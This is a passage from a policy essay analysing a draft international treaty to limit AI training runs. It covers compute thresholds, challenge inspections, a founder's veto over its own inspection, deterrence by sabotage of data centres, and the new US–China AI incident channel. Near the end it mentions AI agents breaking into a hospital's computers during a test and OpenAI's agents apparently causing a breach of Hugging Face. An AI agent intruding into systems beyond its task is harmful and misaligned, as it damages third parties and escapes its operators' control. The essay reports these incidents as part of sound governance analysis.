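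The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so the limit gives the treaty's members a long time to respond to a small unmonitored cluster. The limits on Iran's uranium were also meant to give other states time to respond.

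If one member suspects another, the procedure runs as follows:

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 36 hours | The accused state confirms that it has received the concern |
| Clarification | 5 days | The accused state explains |
| Decision on an inspection | None | The Executive Council decides whether to call one |
| Access | 24 hours after the call | The accused state admits inspectors; until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it |
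| Finding | None | The Council decides whether there was a violation |
| Measures | None | The Council can require more monitoring or restrictions, require the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" |

Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The draft allows five days for clarification, half the chemical convention's ten, and Scher and colleagues rightly say that even five may be too long. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^24 operations in less than three days, before the explanation was due. A member can skip the clarification and request an inspection immediately, but the Council has no deadline for its decision. The same chips would pass the draft's lower limit for further training of an existing model, 10^23 operations, in about seven hours, too soon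 for any inspection to prevent it.

Monitoring at declared sites is meant to cover these faster cases. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve a large run in writing before it starts, and the treaty's technical body can order a precautionary pause. Scher and colleagues also considered slowing violations by destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of AI chips. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

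Challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared sites, which are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 chips could therefore go undetected by satellite and reach the cap in six days. Sales records help narrow the search. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Most of the other 4.5 million probably have lawful owners, but a secret project would need only a tiny fraction of them.

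The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. This limit protects states from speculative searches, but inspectors with 200 equally suspicious buildings on their list would have only a 10% chance of visiting the right one within a year. The limit is tolerable if spies or whistleblowers can tell inspectors where to look, so the draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation.

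### A veto over one's own inspection

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. All its proactive decisions need consensus, and the draft expressly applies this rule to challenge inspections. Because the draft has no rule excluding the accused state from the vote, either country could block an inspection of itself by voting no. Both sides must also approve the inspection team, so the accused state could object to individual inspectors.

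| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council disagrees about an inspection | It goes ahead | It does not |
| Votes needed to stop it | 31 of 41 | One |
| Vote of the accused state | Excluded | Counts, if it sits on the Council |
| Limit on inspections | None | 20 a year in one country |

The Council would also need consensus to find that either founder had broken the treaty, so each founder could veto a finding against itself and block the restrictions, surrender of hardware and sanctions that depend on that finding. Other states would lack this protection unless a founder chose to shield them or they joined the Council and gained their own veto.

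The same kind of veto has the opposite effect at a declared data centre, where a training run needs the approval of both countries' inspectors. A disagreement therefore stops a run at a declared site but lets one continue at a hidden site, which gives a founder planning to cheat a reason to hide the site.

One reason for the rule is that the two governments would be unlikely to sign a treaty that let others send inspectors into their military sites, and an agreement without either government would be of little use. Another is that a founder could discover a violation without a challenge inspection, since Scher and colleagues expect both to keep watching each other with satellites and spies, and the technical body must give each founder everything it learns. But the founder could not easily prove the violation to anyone else without revealing its sources.

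It would be better if the inspection went ahead unless every Council member voted to stop it. The accuser could then protect the inspection by voting against stopping it, as a veto could have protected the sanctions on Iran. To prevent harassment, each founder could be allowed only a small number of such inspections a year. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, entitled each side to up to 18 inspections a year without needing the other's permission for each one. The draft only allows the Council to approve up to 20.

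A founder could still refuse to admit inspectors, as Russia did when it stopped New START inspections in 2022, before suspending its participation in the treaty the next year. But under an automatic rule, every member could see that the refusal was a violation, whereas the current draft allows a founder to veto an inspection legally.

A state can also avoid inspection by leaving the treaty. The draft agreement requires it to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. This is much stronger on paper than the withdrawal rule North Korea used, but a state that leaves to build a prohibited system is unlikely to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including chip licences that need several states' approval and placing data centres in third countries that could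 seize them.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If the Executive Council is deadlocked, the draft lets a member act alone. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty may take protective actions without the Council's approval. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians where practical, and stop when the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

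*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that even without a treaty, rival powers already have the means to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. It calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that feared a rival's bid for dominance could spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, and finally attack its data centres. Knowing this, no state would expect such a bid to succeed.

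The argument for deterrence by sabotage has strengths. Frontier data centres are large, fixed and full of delicate equipment, so they are easier to disrupt than to defend. Sabotage also removes the gain from a violation, whereas no fine or sanction would be large enough to deter a government that thinks superintelligence would make it unbeatable. The threat also works between states that would never let each other's inspectors in. Scher and colleagues add that deterrence is clearer if the treaty states openly what members may do.

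The risk of error is the most serious objection. By the earlier formula, a measure is worth taking when the probability of a violation exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the harm it does if the target is innocent and L is the harm it prevents. If a leader expects a mistaken strike to start a war that kills 10 million people, and believes that a successful violation would kill all 8 billion, the threshold is about 0.12%. The leader could then justify an attack even if the target is almost certainly innocent. The draft requires "credible" evidence but does not define the term. It also treats any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence, so a company that miscounted its operations could become a legitimate target.

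The risk of a mistaken attack also grows over time. If each of two rivals has a 2% chance a year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in 20 years is 55% (1 − 0.98^40). Scher and colleagues expect their agreement might have to last for decades. Covert sabotage also creates false alarms, because it is meant to look like an accident. An operator that knows rivals are sabotaging data centres might mistake the faulty update that silenced 100 chips in the earlier example for a foreign attack.

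The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Less than two weeks earlier, the head of the IAEA had told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Waiting for the inspectors would have avoided the error. The draft's short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling, but in a dispute between the founders, a veto could block any ruling.

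The other main objection is that a strike could start a war. The members' promise not to retaliate does not bind states outside the treaty. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would keep the promise after missiles had hit one of its data centres. The threat doesn't deter if neither believes the other would dare to strike, and the result of an actual strike could be worse than many of the violations. The Council would review each protective action afterwards, but it needs consensus to condemn one, so a founder could veto a finding against its own attack.

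Force also has a mixed record at stopping programmes. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the IAEA Board's finding, and the United States joined nine days later. The Pentagon estimated that this set the programme back by one to two years. But after the attacks Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

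The loss could be greater for AI, because trained models and research can be copied before an attack, and a government that expects one has a strong reason to spread its chips among small hidden sites. Sabotage may still be better than nothing against a state that has refused every inspection and is close to building something catastrophic. But it is a poor substitute for a working inspection procedure, because it depends most on accurate information and tends to destroy the access that provides it.

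### What the US–China channel commits them to

Two governments first need a way to ask each other what is going on. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to AI incidents, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI.

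ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. In them, the two governments commit to setting up the channel, exchanging views on risks and benefits, and meeting again. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives a November date, citing the White House.

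| Question | Answer in the sentences that announce the channel |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | None |
| Must a government report one? | No duty stated |
| How soon must it report or reply? | No deadline |
| Who answers? | Nobody named |
| Can either side inspect? | No |
| What happens if one side stays silent? | Nothing |

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a little more detail in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he described a direct channel that the two countries were still setting up to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. His speech shows what the US hopes for but does not bind China.

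Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement, or even that they had understood it in the same way.

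Cold War agreements show what a firmer commitment would look like. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they had no duty to use it in particular cases until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. Without such a duty, a government can refuse to talk. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

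Two analyses written before the September agreement explain how to make a channel useful. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends starting regular meetings with a narrow scope before a crisis, modelled partly on the two countries' long-running talks about military encounters at sea. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will yield "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments also have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action.

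The September agreement is still worth having. In Scher and colleagues' staged plan, secure communication between the two governments comes long before inspections or limits on training. A quick call could also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, the kind of error that makes sabotage so dangerous. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. An early explanation, with an offer to help trace the agents' actions, could stop Beijing from retaliating.

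A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI took a week after the breach of Hugging Face to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and no federal law requires AI developers in general to report such an incident to the federal government. Even if the United States and China agreed to warn each other within an hour, American officials might still first learn of such an attack from China.
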